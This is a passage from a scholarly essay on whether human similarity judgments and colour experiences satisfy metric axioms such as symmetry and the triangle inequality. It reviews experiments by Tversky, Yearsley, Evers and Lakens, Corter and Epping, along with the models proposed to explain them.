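Only the last rule matches Tversky and Gati's finding that the ends of the corner are further apart than the ends of the line. This rule satisfies the triangle inequality, since 2 is no more than 1 + 1, but it violates additivity because two steps along the line give a distance of 1.41 instead of 2.

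There are also reasons to expect distances to level off in this way. *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality* (Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann, 2008) starts from Shepard's law and shows that similarity measures based on it allow each stimulus to be represented by its similarity to all the others, an idea that should appeal to structuralists about experience. The resulting space has its own metric, and in the standard construction two stimuli with similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart. One step along a dimension, with a similarity of 0.37, then gives a distance of about 1.1. Two steps, with a similarity of 0.14, give about 1.3, instead of the 2.2 that doubling would give. No distance can exceed √2, or about 1.41. Jäkel and his co-authors find this upper limit psychologically appealing. It fits the thought that when two things are already very different, like a teapot and a giraffe, it is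 not obvious that any others could be a hundred times more different.

For the ends of the corner to be further apart than the ends of the line, the levelling off has to happen on each dimension separately, before the dimensions are combined, as it does in the square-root rule. If distances add up along a line, putting them all through the same curve afterwards leaves the pairs in the same order, so the ends of the corner still cannot be further apart.

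The square-root rule assumes that a dimension's contribution depends only on the difference between the two items' values (intradimensional subtractivity), and that the contributions of different dimensions add up (interdimensional additivity). Gati and Tversky, in *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, collected similarity judgments of forms and figures from 244 high school and undergraduate students and found effects contrary to both assumptions. They also found that giving two figures an extra dimension with the same value on each made them more similar. This is hard to explain with the square-root, Euclidean or city-block rule, because under all three a dimension on which two items do not differ adds nothing to the distance between them. One would expect it if people count shared features.

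Scheirer, Wilber and colleagues (2013), in *Good Recognition is Non-Metric*, accept that a metric without additive segments could survive Tversky and Gati's test, but they doubt that this helps. They cite Tversky and Koehler's finding that people's probability estimates broke a related rule. This is weak evidence, since judgments of probability and similarity may have little in common.

The more serious problem with giving up additivity is that the defender can no longer draw the plants as points on a page and measure their dissimilarities with a ruler. In an ordinary space of two or three dimensions, the kind that multidimensional scaling usually produces, lengths along a straight line add up by definition. The defender can still say that the similarities form a metric space, but the claim that some metric fits the data is not very informative, because the axioms are so weak.

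### A version for similarity ratings

Psychologists collect ratings of similarity more often than ratings of dissimilarity, and it isn't obvious what the triangle inequality implies for them. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, note that one cannot just put a minus sign in front of each distance, because people think of similarity as a positive quantity and rate it on positive scales. They use Shepard's law instead, with Sim(A,B) = e^(−d(A,B)). The derivation takes three lines:

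- The triangle inequality is d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C).
- Changing the signs reverses the inequality, so −d(A,C) ≥ −d(A,B) − d(B,C).
- Raising e to the power of each side turns the sum into a product: Sim(A,C) ≥ Sim(A,B) × Sim(B,C).

Under the multiplicative triangle inequality, if Jamaica's similarity to Cuba is 0.8 and Cuba's similarity to Russia is 0.7, then Jamaica's similarity to Russia must be at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

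To test whether people's similarity ratings obey the triangle inequality, Yearsley and colleagues recruited 431 participants online. One group rated pairs from 19 triplets of countries, and the other rated pairs from 21 triplets of more general items, such as a razor, a knife and a fork. The experimenters chose each triplet so that item A would resemble B and B would resemble C, but A and C would have little in common. Participants saw both items of a pair at once and rated their similarity from 1 to 9. The experimenters excluded people whose ratings barely varied or swung between the extremes, which left 191 participants for the countries and 197 for the general items. They then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

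Someone who answers at random will sometimes violate the inequality. Yearsley and colleagues checked every possible combination of three ratings and found that 25 per cent violate it, so they counted a triplet as evidence against the inequality only if significantly more than 25 per cent of participants violated it. By that standard, 4 of the 19 country triplets and 10 of the 21 general triplets were violations, whereas chance alone should produce about 1 in 20. Tversky's own example was one of these violations.

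| Triplet (A, B, C) | Participants violating the inequality |
|---|---|
| Razor, knife, fork | 59.4% |
| Feather, fur, bear | 54.3% |
| India, Pakistan, Iran | 49.7% |
| Jamaica, Cuba, Russia | 41.4% |
| Mexico, USA, Canada | 39.3% |
| Spain, France, Switzerland | 27.2% |
| Australia, UK, Zimbabwe | 7.9% |

The result for countries depends on how the lowest ratings are handled. If a participant gives A and B the lowest rating, their similarity becomes 0, so the product is also 0 and no violation is possible. When Yearsley and colleagues left out such responses for A and B and for B and C, and raised the chance rate to 33 per cent to match, the number of general triplets with violations rose to 14 of 21. The number of country triplets with violations fell to 3 of 19, which was no longer significantly more than chance (p = .067).

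Yearsley and colleagues picked triplets that seemed likely to violate the inequality, so their results do not measure how often a random triplet would. They accept that a critical reader could call the evidence for widespread violations weak, and they claim only to have shown that people sometimes violate the inequality. They cite an earlier study by Voorspoels and colleagues in which the highest rate of violations was 0.13 per cent, although that study calculated similarities from lists of features instead of asking people to rate them.

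Even the existence proof is less secure than it looks, because noise can produce violations more than 25 per cent of the time. Yearsley and colleagues consider that figure conservative, but it is the rate for people who answer at random. Consider someone whose settled opinion is that A and B deserve a 7, B and C a 7, and A and C a 6. Rescaled from 0 to 1, these ratings are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.625, which satisfy the inequality, since 0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.56. An error of one point in the wrong direction on any of the three ratings would violate it. For triplets this close to the limit, ordinary carelessness could produce violations almost half of the time. Only the razor and feather triplets had rates above 50 per cent.

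### The scale again

Rescaling the similarities can also change whether they violate the multiplicative version. Suppose the similarities are 0.7 for A and B, 0.7 for B and C, and 0.2 for A and C. The product of the first two is 0.49, which is more than 0.2, so they violate the inequality. Multiplying all three by 0.4 gives 0.28, 0.28 and 0.08. The product is now 0.0784, which is less than 0.08, so the inequality holds. This is equivalent to the additive constant problem because, under Shepard's law, multiplying every similarity by 0.4 adds about 0.92 to every distance.

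Yearsley and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes a linear scale, and say they know of no evidence against one. They add that some pairs have no similarity at all, which gives the scale a natural zero. But multiplying the ratings by 0.4 would leave that zero unchanged. The test also requires a 9 to mean "as similar as a thing is to itself". People may well have used 9 for the most similar pairs they expected to see, such as two neighbouring countries, which are much less alike than a country and itself. The participants never rated an item against itself, so there is no way to check.

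The bottom of the scale also causes a problem, because under Shepard's law a similarity of 0 corresponds to an infinite distance. Suppose a participant sees hardly any similarity in any of the three pairs and rates them 2, 2 and 1. The rating of 1 becomes a similarity of 0, so the participant counts as violating the inequality, because the product of the other two similarities is small but still more than 0.

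Finally, the test depends on the shape of Shepard's curve. If the other two pairs are each rated 0.7, replacing the exponential curve with a Gaussian one lowers the minimum similarity of A and C from 0.49 to about 0.24, so a rating of 0.3 would violate the triangle inequality under the exponential curve but not under the Gaussian. Yearsley and colleagues reply that the Gaussian curve suits people trained at length on easily confused stimuli, whereas their participants rated easily distinguished items once each. That is a fair reason to prefer the exponential, but a quadratic curve fitted Marjieh and colleagues' ratings nearly as well, so the choice is too uncertain to support a strict test.

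### One space or several

The Jamaica example is just as intuitively convincing despite these difficulties, perhaps because it is about which features people compare rather than the size of three distances. People compare Jamaica with Cuba by location and Cuba with Russia by politics. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* describes the same pattern in analogies.

A 2017 paper reports an experiment in which people rated analogies between word pairs, using twelve sets of three pairs. Their ratings violated the triangle inequality. For example, a nurse is to a patient roughly as a mother is to a baby, and a mother is to a baby roughly as a frog is to a tadpole, but a nurse is not to a patient as a frog is to a tadpole. The first analogy is about care and the second is about growing up, so the mother and baby pair resembles two pairs that have no relation in common.

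A defender of the triangle inequality can argue that it applies only to distances within one space. If people give more weight to location for one pair of countries and to politics for another, their ratings come from different spaces, each of which could be metric. Suppose Jamaica and Cuba are 0 apart in location and 10 apart in politics, Cuba and Russia are 10 apart in location and 0 apart in politics, and Jamaica and Russia are 10 apart in both. With equal weights of one half, the distances are 5, 5 and 10, which satisfy the inequality. If people instead give nine-tenths of the weight to whatever each of the first two pairs has in common, those distances shrink to 1 and 1 while the third stays at 10, which violates the inequality.

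Yearsley and colleagues, who favour a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum theory, object that explanations of this kind are too easy to produce. Krumhansl proposed that people compare items within the dimensions they share, and Nosofsky's model of categorisation has adjustable weights for attention, but neither predicts when the weights will change or by how much. The objection applies equally to Tversky's contrast model, whose weights are also adjustable. An experimenter could make the explanation testable by fixing the respect in which people compare the countries. Asked only about politics, people should rate Jamaica and Cuba as very different, and the violation should disappear. If it did, the axiom would still hold for each respect separately, but a table of overall similarity ratings would no longer describe a single space.

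## How the other items in view change similarity

People may compare Jamaica with Cuba by location but Cuba with Russia by politics. Tversky thought that the basis they use depends partly on the other items in view. He argued that replacing one item in a set can change the similarity of the remaining items.

Context dependence rules out a single distance between Austria and Sweden that holds in every list of countries, but it breaks no metric axiom. Suppose Austria is 2 away from Sweden and 3 from Hungary in one list, and 3 from Sweden and 2 from Hungary in another. If Sweden and Hungary are 4 apart in both lists, each set of distances satisfies minimality, symmetry and the triangle inequality.

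### Faces and countries

In Tversky's first demonstration, 50 people saw a drawing of a neutral face above drawings of one frowning and two smiling faces, and picked the one most similar to the neutral face. For another 50 people, a second frowning face replaced one of the smiling ones. In a second study, two groups of 35 made the same kind of choice with 20 sets of countries. In the set for Austria, one group's options included Poland, and the other group saw Norway instead.

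| Target | Option that varied | Share choosing each constant option | Share choosing the option that varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral face | Second smiling face | Frowning 44%, smiling 42% | 14% |
| Neutral face | Second frowning face | Frowning 12%, smiling 80% | 8% |
| Austria | Poland | Sweden 49%, Hungary 36% | 15% |
| Austria | Norway | Sweden 14%, Hungary 60% | 26% |

In both examples, changing one option reversed the order of the other two. With the faces, the reversal depends on a lead of only one person in 50 (44 to 42 per cent), but the smiling face's rise from 42 to 80 per cent is large. The shift in the Austrian example was unusually large, compared with an average of 9 percentage points in the predicted direction across all 20 sets of countries. When Tversky and Gati asked two groups of 33 people to rank the options instead, the average shift in first places was 11 points,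 but Sweden's share of first places for Austria moved by only 3.

Tversky's explanation was that a feature becomes more salient when it is useful for sorting the items in view. He called this usefulness diagnosticity. The feature "real" is useless for sorting a set of actual animals, because they all have it, but it becomes useful once the set includes a centaur and a mermaid. The proposed mechanism has three steps:

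1. People sort the items in view into groups of similar things.
2. The features that define the groups become more salient.
3. Items that share those features become more similar.

Replacing one country in Tversky and Gati's set for Israel changed both how people grouped the countries and which one they ranked most similar to Israel. When the other countries were England, Iran and Syria, 72 per cent of a separate group of people sorted the four into Muslim and non-Muslim countries, which put Israel with England. When France replaced Syria, 84 per cent sorted them into European and Middle Eastern countries, which put Israel with Iran. With the same replacement, the share of people who ranked England most similar to Israel fell from 37.5 to 24.2 per cent, and the share who ranked Iran most similar rose from 37.5 to 45.5 per cent.

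Over the 20 sets, replacing one country shifted the grouping of the target by an average of 61 percentage points, but shifted first places in the similarity rankings by an average of only 11. Even if grouping does change similarity, most of what people consider when judging similarity seems unaffected.

### Longer lists

The same reasoning predicts an extension effect. "European" doesn't help people sort a list of European countries, but it does once the list includes American countries, so two European countries should then seem more alike. Lennart Sjöberg had found that string instruments seemed more similar to each other when a clarinet joined the list. But people may have rated the string instruments higher only because they wanted to use the whole rating scale and had given the low ratings to pairs with the clarinet.

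Tversky and Gati avoided this problem by using only pairs of neighbouring countries. Some people rated eight European pairs, some rated eight American pairs, and others rated four of each. On a 20-point scale, the average similarity rating was 0.57 points higher in the mixed lists (p < .05).

Nearly all of this increase came from the American pairs, whose ratings rose by an average of 1.0 point, with seven of the eight going up. Ratings of the European pairs rose by an average of only 0.14. Four went up and four went down, including the rating for Sweden and Norway, which fell by two points. The theory predicts a rise on both continents. Since a single group of 30 to 36 people rated the all-American list, the result could also mean that this group happened to give low ratings.

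Even a small context effect matters when researchers use similarity ratings as measurements, because they choose the list of items. Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026), in *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, collected similarity judgments of medical images and household items in different contexts and trained computer vision models on those judgments. The models' performance varied widely with the context in which people had made the judgments.

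### More similar and more different

The wording of the question is also part of the context. Most researchers assume that difference is the opposite of similarity, so they can convert ratings of one into ratings of the other by reversing the scale. This is usually safe. When Tversky and Gati collected both kinds of rating for 21 pairs of countries, the correlation was −0.98.

They found an exception when they asked people to compare well-known pairs of countries with obscure ones. One group of 30 people chose which of two pairs was more similar, and another 30 chose which was more different. For example, 67 per cent of the first group thought West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, and 70 per cent of the second group thought them more different. If the two judgments were opposites, the percentages for the well-known pair would add up to 100. Over 20 such choices,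 the sum averaged 113.5 (p < .01), with 14 sums above 100, five below and one exactly 100.

The contrast model can explain this if people give more weight to shared features when judging similarity, and more to distinctive features when judging difference. Suppose the Germanys have 8 shared and 8 distinctive features, while Ceylon and Nepal, which the Israeli students knew less about, have 3 of each. If shared features count double in judgments of similarity, the Germanys score 16 − 8 = 8 and the other pair 6 − 3 = 3. If distinctive features count double in judgments of difference, the scores for difference are again 8 and 3, so the Germanys are rated both more similar and more different than Ceylon and Nepal.

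*Similarity involving attributes and relations* reports the same pattern with a different cause. People compared a standard with two options, one that shared a relation with it and one that shared an attribute. They tended to pick the relational match as both more similar to the standard and more different from it. The two judgments imply opposite orders of distance from the standard, so no rescaling can turn one into the other. Each could still fit a metric space, but they could not both fit the same one.

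### Did the similarity change, or only the choice?

*Comparison and choice* (Medin, Goldstone and Markman, 1995) proposes a simpler possible explanation for the results of Tversky's face and country studies. An added option can take choices from a similar option, just as a shop that starts selling chocolate ice cream may sell less vanilla even though nobody likes vanilla any less.

Suppose that half of all people think a neutral face is more like a frown, and half think it is more like a smile. If the options are one frowning and two smiling faces, the frowning face gets 50 per cent of the choices and the smiling faces might get 25 per cent each. With two frowning faces and one smiling face, the figures are reversed. Through this substitution effect, the frowning face has lost 25 percentage points and the smiling face has gained 25, although nobody has changed their view of how similar the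 faces are.

Tversky's figures give a lower limit on the real change. If everyone who picked the extra smiling face preferred the other smiling face to the frowning one, and everyone who picked the extra frowning face preferred the other frowning face to the smiling one, the share of people who find the frowning face closer than the smiling one falls from 44 to 20 per cent. Substitution therefore cannot explain at least 24 points of the shift. For Austria, the same calculation gives a fall from 49 to 40 per cent in the share who find Sweden closer than Hungary. With 35 people in each group, a difference of 9 points could easily be chance.

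Evers and Lakens (2014) tested the substitution account directly in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*. They preregistered replications of both studies and ran each with Dutch students and with American online workers. Participants first chose the most similar option, as in Tversky's studies, and then ranked all three. The ranking shows whether someone places the frowning face above the smiling one wherever they put the extra face, so substitution cannot affect it. In the table, a positive number is a shift in the direction Tversky predicted.

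| Sample | People | Shift in choices (points) | Shift in rankings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Dutch students | 254 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Faces, American online workers | 202 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Countries, Dutch students | 198 | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| Countries, American online workers | 201 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Evers and Lakens combined the four samples and found a small effect on choices, with a standardised size (Cohen's d) of 0.23 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.43. The effect on rankings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.25, so it was not significantly different from zero.

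The evidence therefore still supports Tversky's claim that the options affect which item people choose, though the effect is smaller than he reported. His claim that the options change similarity itself has much less support. The country studies don't support it once substitution is removed. The faces produced the effect in one sample but not in the other, and Evers and Lakens suggest that the positive result was either a fluke or a sign that diagnosticity affects similarity only when people can see the relevant features. The second suggestion doesn't explain the Dutch result, because those students saw the same faces. A small effect is still possible. Evers and Lakens cite an unpublished experiment by Medin and Kroll with geometric shapes, in which rankings went the predicted way 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance.

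### Context effects without substitution

Other experiments give better evidence that context changes similarity. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) asked people to rate pairs of words rather than choose between options, so an extra option could not draw choices away from the others. People rated sunrise and sunset as less similar than sunrise and sunbeam when they saw the pairs separately, but as more similar when they saw both pairs together. The researchers proposed that opposites seen on their own draw attention to the one dimension on which they are far apart, here the time of day, and that seeing "sunbeam" as well makes people notice how much sunrise and sunset have in common.

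Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, found that similarity choices can even be circular. On each trial, 58 students saw a standard wedge shape and picked the more similar of two others. The shapes varied in angle, size and colour. Shape A was slightly closer to the standard than B on two dimensions, but B was much closer on the third. B stood in the same relation to C, and C to A. Students tended to pick the shape that was much closer on one dimension, and 25 of the 58 mostly chose B over A, C over B, and A over C. If each shape had a fixed distance from the standard, students would choose the closest shape over both of the others. Substitution cannot explain the circular choices, because students only ever chose between two shapes.

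For each student, the researchers adjusted the differences until all three dimensions mattered about equally. Pilot tests without this adjustment produced no circles. The experiment shows that fixed distances can fail, but it doesn't show that they often do.

*Context effects in similarity judgments* (Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues, 2022) may help explain why diagnosticity has been so hard to reproduce. In the study, 210 people saw a target spiral and three options. Two options were equally similar to the target, one larger than it and the other smaller by the same ratio. The third varied in size. When the third spiral was about as far from the target as the option on the same side (larger or smaller), some people chose it instead of that option. When it was clearly further away, people chose the option on its side more often than the equally similar one on the other side. This attraction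 effect is the opposite of what substitution predicts.

In a second experiment with lines, the switch appeared when the third line was longer than the target but not when it was shorter, possibly because people favoured shorter lines in general. Yearsley and colleagues suggest that diagnosticity and attraction compete, so that an experiment can easily measure a mixture of the two. But they collected only choices, so what they call diagnosticity here may just be substitution. Attraction also occurs when people choose restaurants or job candidates, so it might come from choosing rather than from similarity. However, Yearsley and colleagues cite work by Choplin and Hummel that found attraction in similarity ratings too.

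### Stretching the space

Defenders of geometric models can accept that context changes distances. On their account, each item keeps its position, but context changes how much attention people pay to each dimension. In the city-block version, the distance is

d(a,b) = w₁|a₁ − b₁| + w₂|a₂ − b₂| + …

where a₁ and b₁ are the two items' positions on the first dimension and w₁ is the attention it receives. Raising w₁ stretches the space along that dimension, and lowering it shrinks the space. As long as the weights are positive, the result is always a metric. The many distances between Austria and Sweden would then come from one arrangement of countries, viewed with different weights.

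The objection to adjustable weights in the Jamaica example applies here too. If Sweden is closer to Austria on one dimension and Hungary is closer on another, a researcher who picks the weights after seeing the answers can make either country come out as more similar to Austria.

Cheng (1990), in *Context-Dependent Similarity*, removes this freedom by calculating the weights from the set of items. If a proportion p of the items has an attribute, the attribute's weight is −log₂(1 − 2p + 2p²). The weight is 1 when the attribute divides the set in half, 0.678 when one item in four has it, and 0 when all or none do. Cheng describes each country by four attributes (northern, central, communist and neutral) and adds the weights of those on which two countries differ.

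| Fourth country in the set | Austria to Sweden | Austria to Hungary | Sweden to Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1.678 | 2 | 3.678 |
| Norway | 2 | 1.678 | 3.678 |

Sweden is a northern country and Austria a central one. This difference counts for less when the set includes Poland, because Sweden is then the only northern country. It counts in full when Norway replaces Poland, because two of the four countries are then northern. Austria's nearest neighbour therefore changes from Sweden to Hungary, as in Tversky's data, even though the distances within each set obey all the metric axioms.

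Cheng's example shows that a fixed rule can produce the reversal, but it does not yet test the rule, because Cheng chose the attributes by hand with the result already known. The result also depends heavily on those choices. If Poland counts as northern, Sweden and Hungary tie at a distance of 2 from Austria in the first set. A proper test would take the countries' positions from separate data, fix the rule for the weights, and then predict people's rankings for new sets.

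Goldstone and colleagues came closer to this by comparing rules that predict different results. Suppose the standard face is not smiling, and one option has matching eyes but smiles. If an extra option also smiles, Tversky's account predicts that people will group the two smiling faces together and choose the first one less often. A rule that gives more weight to dimensions with more variety predicts that they will choose it more often, because the shared smile makes mouths less varied and shifts attention to the eyes.

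The results slightly favoured the variety rule. In the first of two experiments, 50.2 per cent chose the option that shared such a feature and 49.0 per cent chose its rival, a difference that was significant only when the researchers combined both experiments. When the standard also had the shared feature, the figures were 48.5 and 50.8 per cent, again as the variety rule predicts. Fewer than 1 per cent chose the extra option, so substitution can have had little effect. If attention weights do follow a rule like this, they changed very little in these experiments.

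Some results would count against attention weights whatever rule sets them. Yearsley and colleagues' spirals differed only in size, so attention could stretch only one dimension. Stretching it multiplies the distances to two equally distant options by the same factor, so neither becomes closer than the other, yet people's preferences between them shifted.

Goldstone and colleagues tried another such test with drawings. A and B had lines of the same thickness but differed in another way, such as orientation. C was the same as B except that its lines were slightly thicker. C therefore differed from A in every way that B did, and also in thickness, so no set of weights can make C closer to A than B is. When people saw all three drawings together, they rated A and B as more similar than A and C, by 278 to 232 on a 550-point scale. When they saw only one pair from each trio, they rated A and B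 at 269 and A and C at 283. This reversal was not significant overall, but it was when A appeared on the right.

The researchers think this happens because people overlook line thickness until it varies. Once people notice it, they count a small difference in thickness as one way the drawings are nearly alike. A defender of attention weights could account for this by letting the weights change from one pair to the next, but would then have several spaces instead of one, as in the Jamaica example.

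## Whether the violations lie in the experience or in the report

Someone who believes that colour experiences form a metric space can accept all of Tversky's data. They can say that the experience of red is as far from the experience of pink as pink is from red, and that the asymmetry in the judgments arises later, when a person remembers the colours, compares them and chooses a number. As Kob notes, people may also misjudge their own experiences and so report the wrong similarities.

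A defender who blames the judging process for every possible violation makes the claim about experience untestable. Three models from psychology avoid this problem because each specifies what must be added to distance, and so makes predictions that could fail. Their inventors meant them as models of similarity data, not of consciousness, so using them here also requires assuming that the distances in the models are distances between experiences.

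### What judging could add to distance

Robert Nosofsky's model of 1991 adds a bias for each item. Epping, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantum Geometric Framework for Modeling Color Similarity Judgments*, apply it to pairs of colours that people see one after the other. Without an optional parameter for direction, and with a suitable unit of distance, the similarity of a to b is

S(a,b) = β(b) × e^(−d(a,b))

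where β(b) is the bias for the second colour. Suppose red and pink are 1 apart in both directions, red has a bias of 1 and pink has a bias of 0.75. The model then gives these similarities:

| First colour | Followed by red | Followed by pink |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Pink | 0.37 | 0.75 |

Pink is more similar to red than red is to pink, although the distance between them is the same in both directions. Pink is also less similar to itself than red is to itself, so the bias produces violations of minimality as well as symmetry.

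If the model is right, researchers can undo the distortion by multiplying the similarities for the two orders, dividing by the two self-similarities and taking the square root. This gives √(0.37 × 0.28 ÷ (1 × 0.75)) = 0.37, which corresponds to the true distance of 1. Without dividing by the self-similarities, they would get √(0.37 × 0.28) = 0.32, which corresponds to a distance of 1.14. A symmetric matrix can therefore still contain the bias that made the original ratings asymmetric.

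The model is easy to refute in principle, because it gives each colour only one bias. Suppose people rate pink followed by red as more similar than red followed by pink, and purple followed by pink as more similar than pink followed by purple. The model then predicts that they will rate purple followed by red as more similar than red followed by purple. If they did the opposite, the asymmetries would form a circle, which no set of biases could produce. This test uses only the order of the ratings, so rescaling them would not change the result. Tversky's contrast model also rules out circles if the saliences of individual features add up, so an absence of circles would not show whether the asymmetries come from a bias in judging or from the features of the items.

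Carol Krumhansl's distance-density model of 1978 adds a term for how crowded each item's neighbourhood is. Corter gives the judged dissimilarity as

d′(a,b) = d(a,b) + αD(a) + βD(b)

where D is the density around an item, such as the number of other items within a certain radius, and α and β are positive weights. The idea is that people make finer distinctions among items in a crowded region, which spreads that region out. Krumhansl suggested that prominent items tend to lie in crowded regions because they have many features and so share features with many other things.

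Suppose China and North Korea are 4 apart, China has five near neighbours and North Korea has two. If each neighbour of the first item adds 0.3 to the dissimilarity and each neighbour of the second adds 0.1, the dissimilarity of China to North Korea is 4 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 5.7, and that of North Korea to China is 4 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 5.1. The model predicts that adding items close to a target will make the target less similar to everything else, which is simple to test.

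The model that Ashby and Perrin proposed in 1988 represents an item as a distribution rather than a single point, because the item's effect on the observer varies from one occasion to the next. The similarity of a to b is the share of a's distribution that falls in the region where b would be the best response. Suppose two items are 4 units apart, with the boundary between their regions halfway. If the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has one of 2, about 2 per cent of the first item's distribution falls on the wrong side of the boundary, compared with about 16 per cent of the second's. The more variable item is therefore more similar to the less variable one than the less variable one is to it. Epping and colleagues explain that North Korea would be the more variable item for someone who knows less about it.

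Researchers could test this model by measuring variability separately, for instance by asking people to match the same colour many times. If the model is right, people should judge the colour with more scattered matches to be more similar to the other colour than the other is to it. It is less clear that the model places the asymmetry in the report, because if the same patch looks slightly different each time, the variation is in the experience. Each momentary experience could still be a point in a metric space.

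Item bias and density are of limited use to the defence because neither can explain violations of the triangle inequality, as long as no bias is greater than 1. In both models, going from a to c through b adds an extra amount for b. This makes the indirect route longer relative to the direct one, but a violation requires the indirect route to be shorter than the direct one. Overlapping distributions can produce violations because a vague item may overlap with two precise items that do not overlap with each other.

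### Corter's test of density

The early evidence for the density model came from old data. Krumhansl found that people confused Morse code signals from the crowded middle of an MDS solution less often than signals about equally far apart near its edge. But crowded items often differ from others in other ways too. Across pairs of digits in one data set, density correlated at 0.77 with the number of shared features, so either could have caused the effect. Appelman and Mayzner (1982) analysed errors in identifying letters and found that density predicted the asymmetries better than the number of features did, but the asymmetries went in the opposite direction from the one Krumhansl's model predicts.

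Corter, a doctoral student of Tversky's, manipulated density directly in six experiments. In the first, 51 students rated the similarity of ellipses. Everyone saw the same nine ellipses and three more that depended on the group. The extra three closely resembled one target ellipse among the nine for one group, and a different target for the other. Crowding a target should have lowered its rated similarity to the rest of the nine, but it had no significant effect, and the small difference between the groups was opposite to the prediction. Corter found the same with schematic faces and with figures that looked like letters. Crowding also had no significant effect in two experiments where people saw pairs of figures or letters very briefly and answered "same" or "different".

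Only the sixth experiment produced an effect. People saw a single letter for a fraction of a second and had to say which it was. The options were C, H, E and O, plus either F and P, which resemble E, or Q and U, which Corter chose to resemble O. Crowding a letter with similar options reduced confusions, as Krumhansl's model predicts. But when Corter analyzed crowding around the letter shown separately from crowding around the letter people gave as their answer, only crowding around the answer mattered. With F and P among the options, someone who glimpses something like an E has more answers to choose from, so they answer "E" less often. The same substitution effect complicated Tversky's study of faces. Even this effect was significant only on a one-tailed test (t(61) = −1.78).

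A defender of the density model could reply that the relevant density is the number of similar things a person has encountered in their life, which three extra ellipses barely change. Corter's experiments don't rule out that version, but it makes no prediction until someone finds a way to measure lifelong density. Corter's results give more support to the general defence that violations can arise in the response, because they show that the set of options can change people's errors without any sign that it changes how similar the letters look.

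### Asymmetry between colours

Colours are a good test case because differences in knowledge should matter little. A person may know far more about China than about North Korea, but most of what there is to know about a patch of red also applies to a patch of pink.

Eleanor Rosch reported in 1975 that people judge an off-red to be more similar to focal red, the best example of the colour, than focal red is to the off-red. This fits Tversky's account if focal colours are more prominent. But later results conflict. Polk and colleagues found that participants gave asymmetric ratings after seeing some colours more often than others. They also compared focal blue and green with less typical shades but, according to Epping and colleagues, did not reproduce Rosch's asymmetries. Studies of faces also disagree. The results of one that varied facial expressions matched Rosch's, while Best and Goldstone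 (2019), who varied the colour of faces, found the opposite asymmetry in two of three experiments.

Epping and colleagues collected more systematic data on nine strongly saturated colours, evenly spaced in hue. Participants saw one colour patch for a quarter of a second and, after a gap of the same length, a second patch. They then rated the pair from 0 (most similar) to 7 (most different). In two versions of the experiment, the second patch stayed on the screen until they answered. In another, it disappeared after a quarter of a second. The researchers analysed data from 40 participants, each of whom rated all 81 ordered combinations four times. Participants were consistent, as the median correlation between a person's ratings in the first and second halves of the session was between 0.83 and 0.91 in each version.

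Order significantly affected the ratings of 6 of the 36 pairs of different colours, or 2 after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, one would expect about two significant results by chance. A sample of 40 may have been too small to detect smaller asymmetries, but order had little effect on the overall structure. The average ratings shared 90 per cent of their variance with those of ten other people who saw both colours at once.

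Epping and colleagues then tried to predict the asymmetries from salience, which they calculated in two ways. One formula divides the largest of a colour's red, green and blue screen values by the sum of all three, and the other measures how far those values are from the grey background. Each explained 25 per cent of the variance in the asymmetries. Their agreement is unsurprising, because both give the top score to the screen's three primaries (pure red, green and blue) and lower, almost identical scores to the other six colours. For half of the 36 pairs, the two colours have practically the same salience, so neither formula predicts an asymmetry.

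The direction of the asymmetry also fits poorly with Tversky's account. Colours tended to seem more similar when the primary came first, whereas Rosch found greater similarity when the focal colour was the referent. The results may differ because Epping and colleagues defined focal colours by their screen values, and pure screen green is not necessarily the shade most people would pick as the best example of green. But if the direction depends on how researchers define salience, salience does not yet explain it.

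Item bias did somewhat better. When Epping and colleagues fitted a three-dimensional MDS model to each person's ratings, giving every colour its own bias reduced the squared error by 22 per cent, enough to justify the nine extra parameters on a standard measure that penalises complexity. A quantum model with one parameter did better still. Some of the improvement from item bias may be unrelated to asymmetry, because the model used the same colour space for everyone, so the biases could also have captured a tendency in some people to see all the colours as more alike than other people did.

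### Triangle violations in the same data

Epping and colleagues also checked their ratings against the multiplicative triangle inequality, which requires the similarity of a to c to be at least the similarity of a to b multiplied by the similarity of b to c. They converted each participant's average ratings into similarities, with a rating of 0 becoming 1 and a rating of 7 becoming 0. With 40 participants and seven possible intermediate colours, each ordered pair of colours could produce up to 280 violations. They found more violations than their quantum model predicted, and in a different pattern. They write that any reasonable multidimensional scaling (MDS) model would predict none.

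That is true of the similarities that Shepard's law gives, but not of the ratings that their own MDS model produces. The model assigns the most distant pair of colours a rating of 7, which becomes a similarity of 0. Suppose three colours lie on a straight line, each 1 away from the next, and the two outer colours are the most distant pair in the set. Their similarities are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.14, which just satisfy the inequality. Stretching the scale so that the lowest similarity becomes 0 and the highest stays 1 changes them to 0.27, 0.27 and 0. The product of the first two is now 0.07, which is more than the third, so the inequality fails even though the colours lie in a metric space.

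Participants may well have stretched the scale in this way. They saw all nine colours before they began, so that they could consider how to use the ratings, and it would be natural to save 7 for the most different pairs. The researchers also did not compare the number of violations with the number that noise would produce, a comparison Yearsley and colleagues had made for countries. Ordinary use of the rating scale can produce violations even if colour experiences form a metric space, so the violations are weak evidence that colour experience violates the triangle inequality.

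### What the order of two colours might change

The asymmetries are harder to dismiss, because rescaling the ratings cannot remove them. Suppose people reliably rate green followed by orange as more similar than orange followed by green. Seeing green first might change how the orange looks, the comparison might depend on what people remember or attend to, or the order might affect only how they answer.

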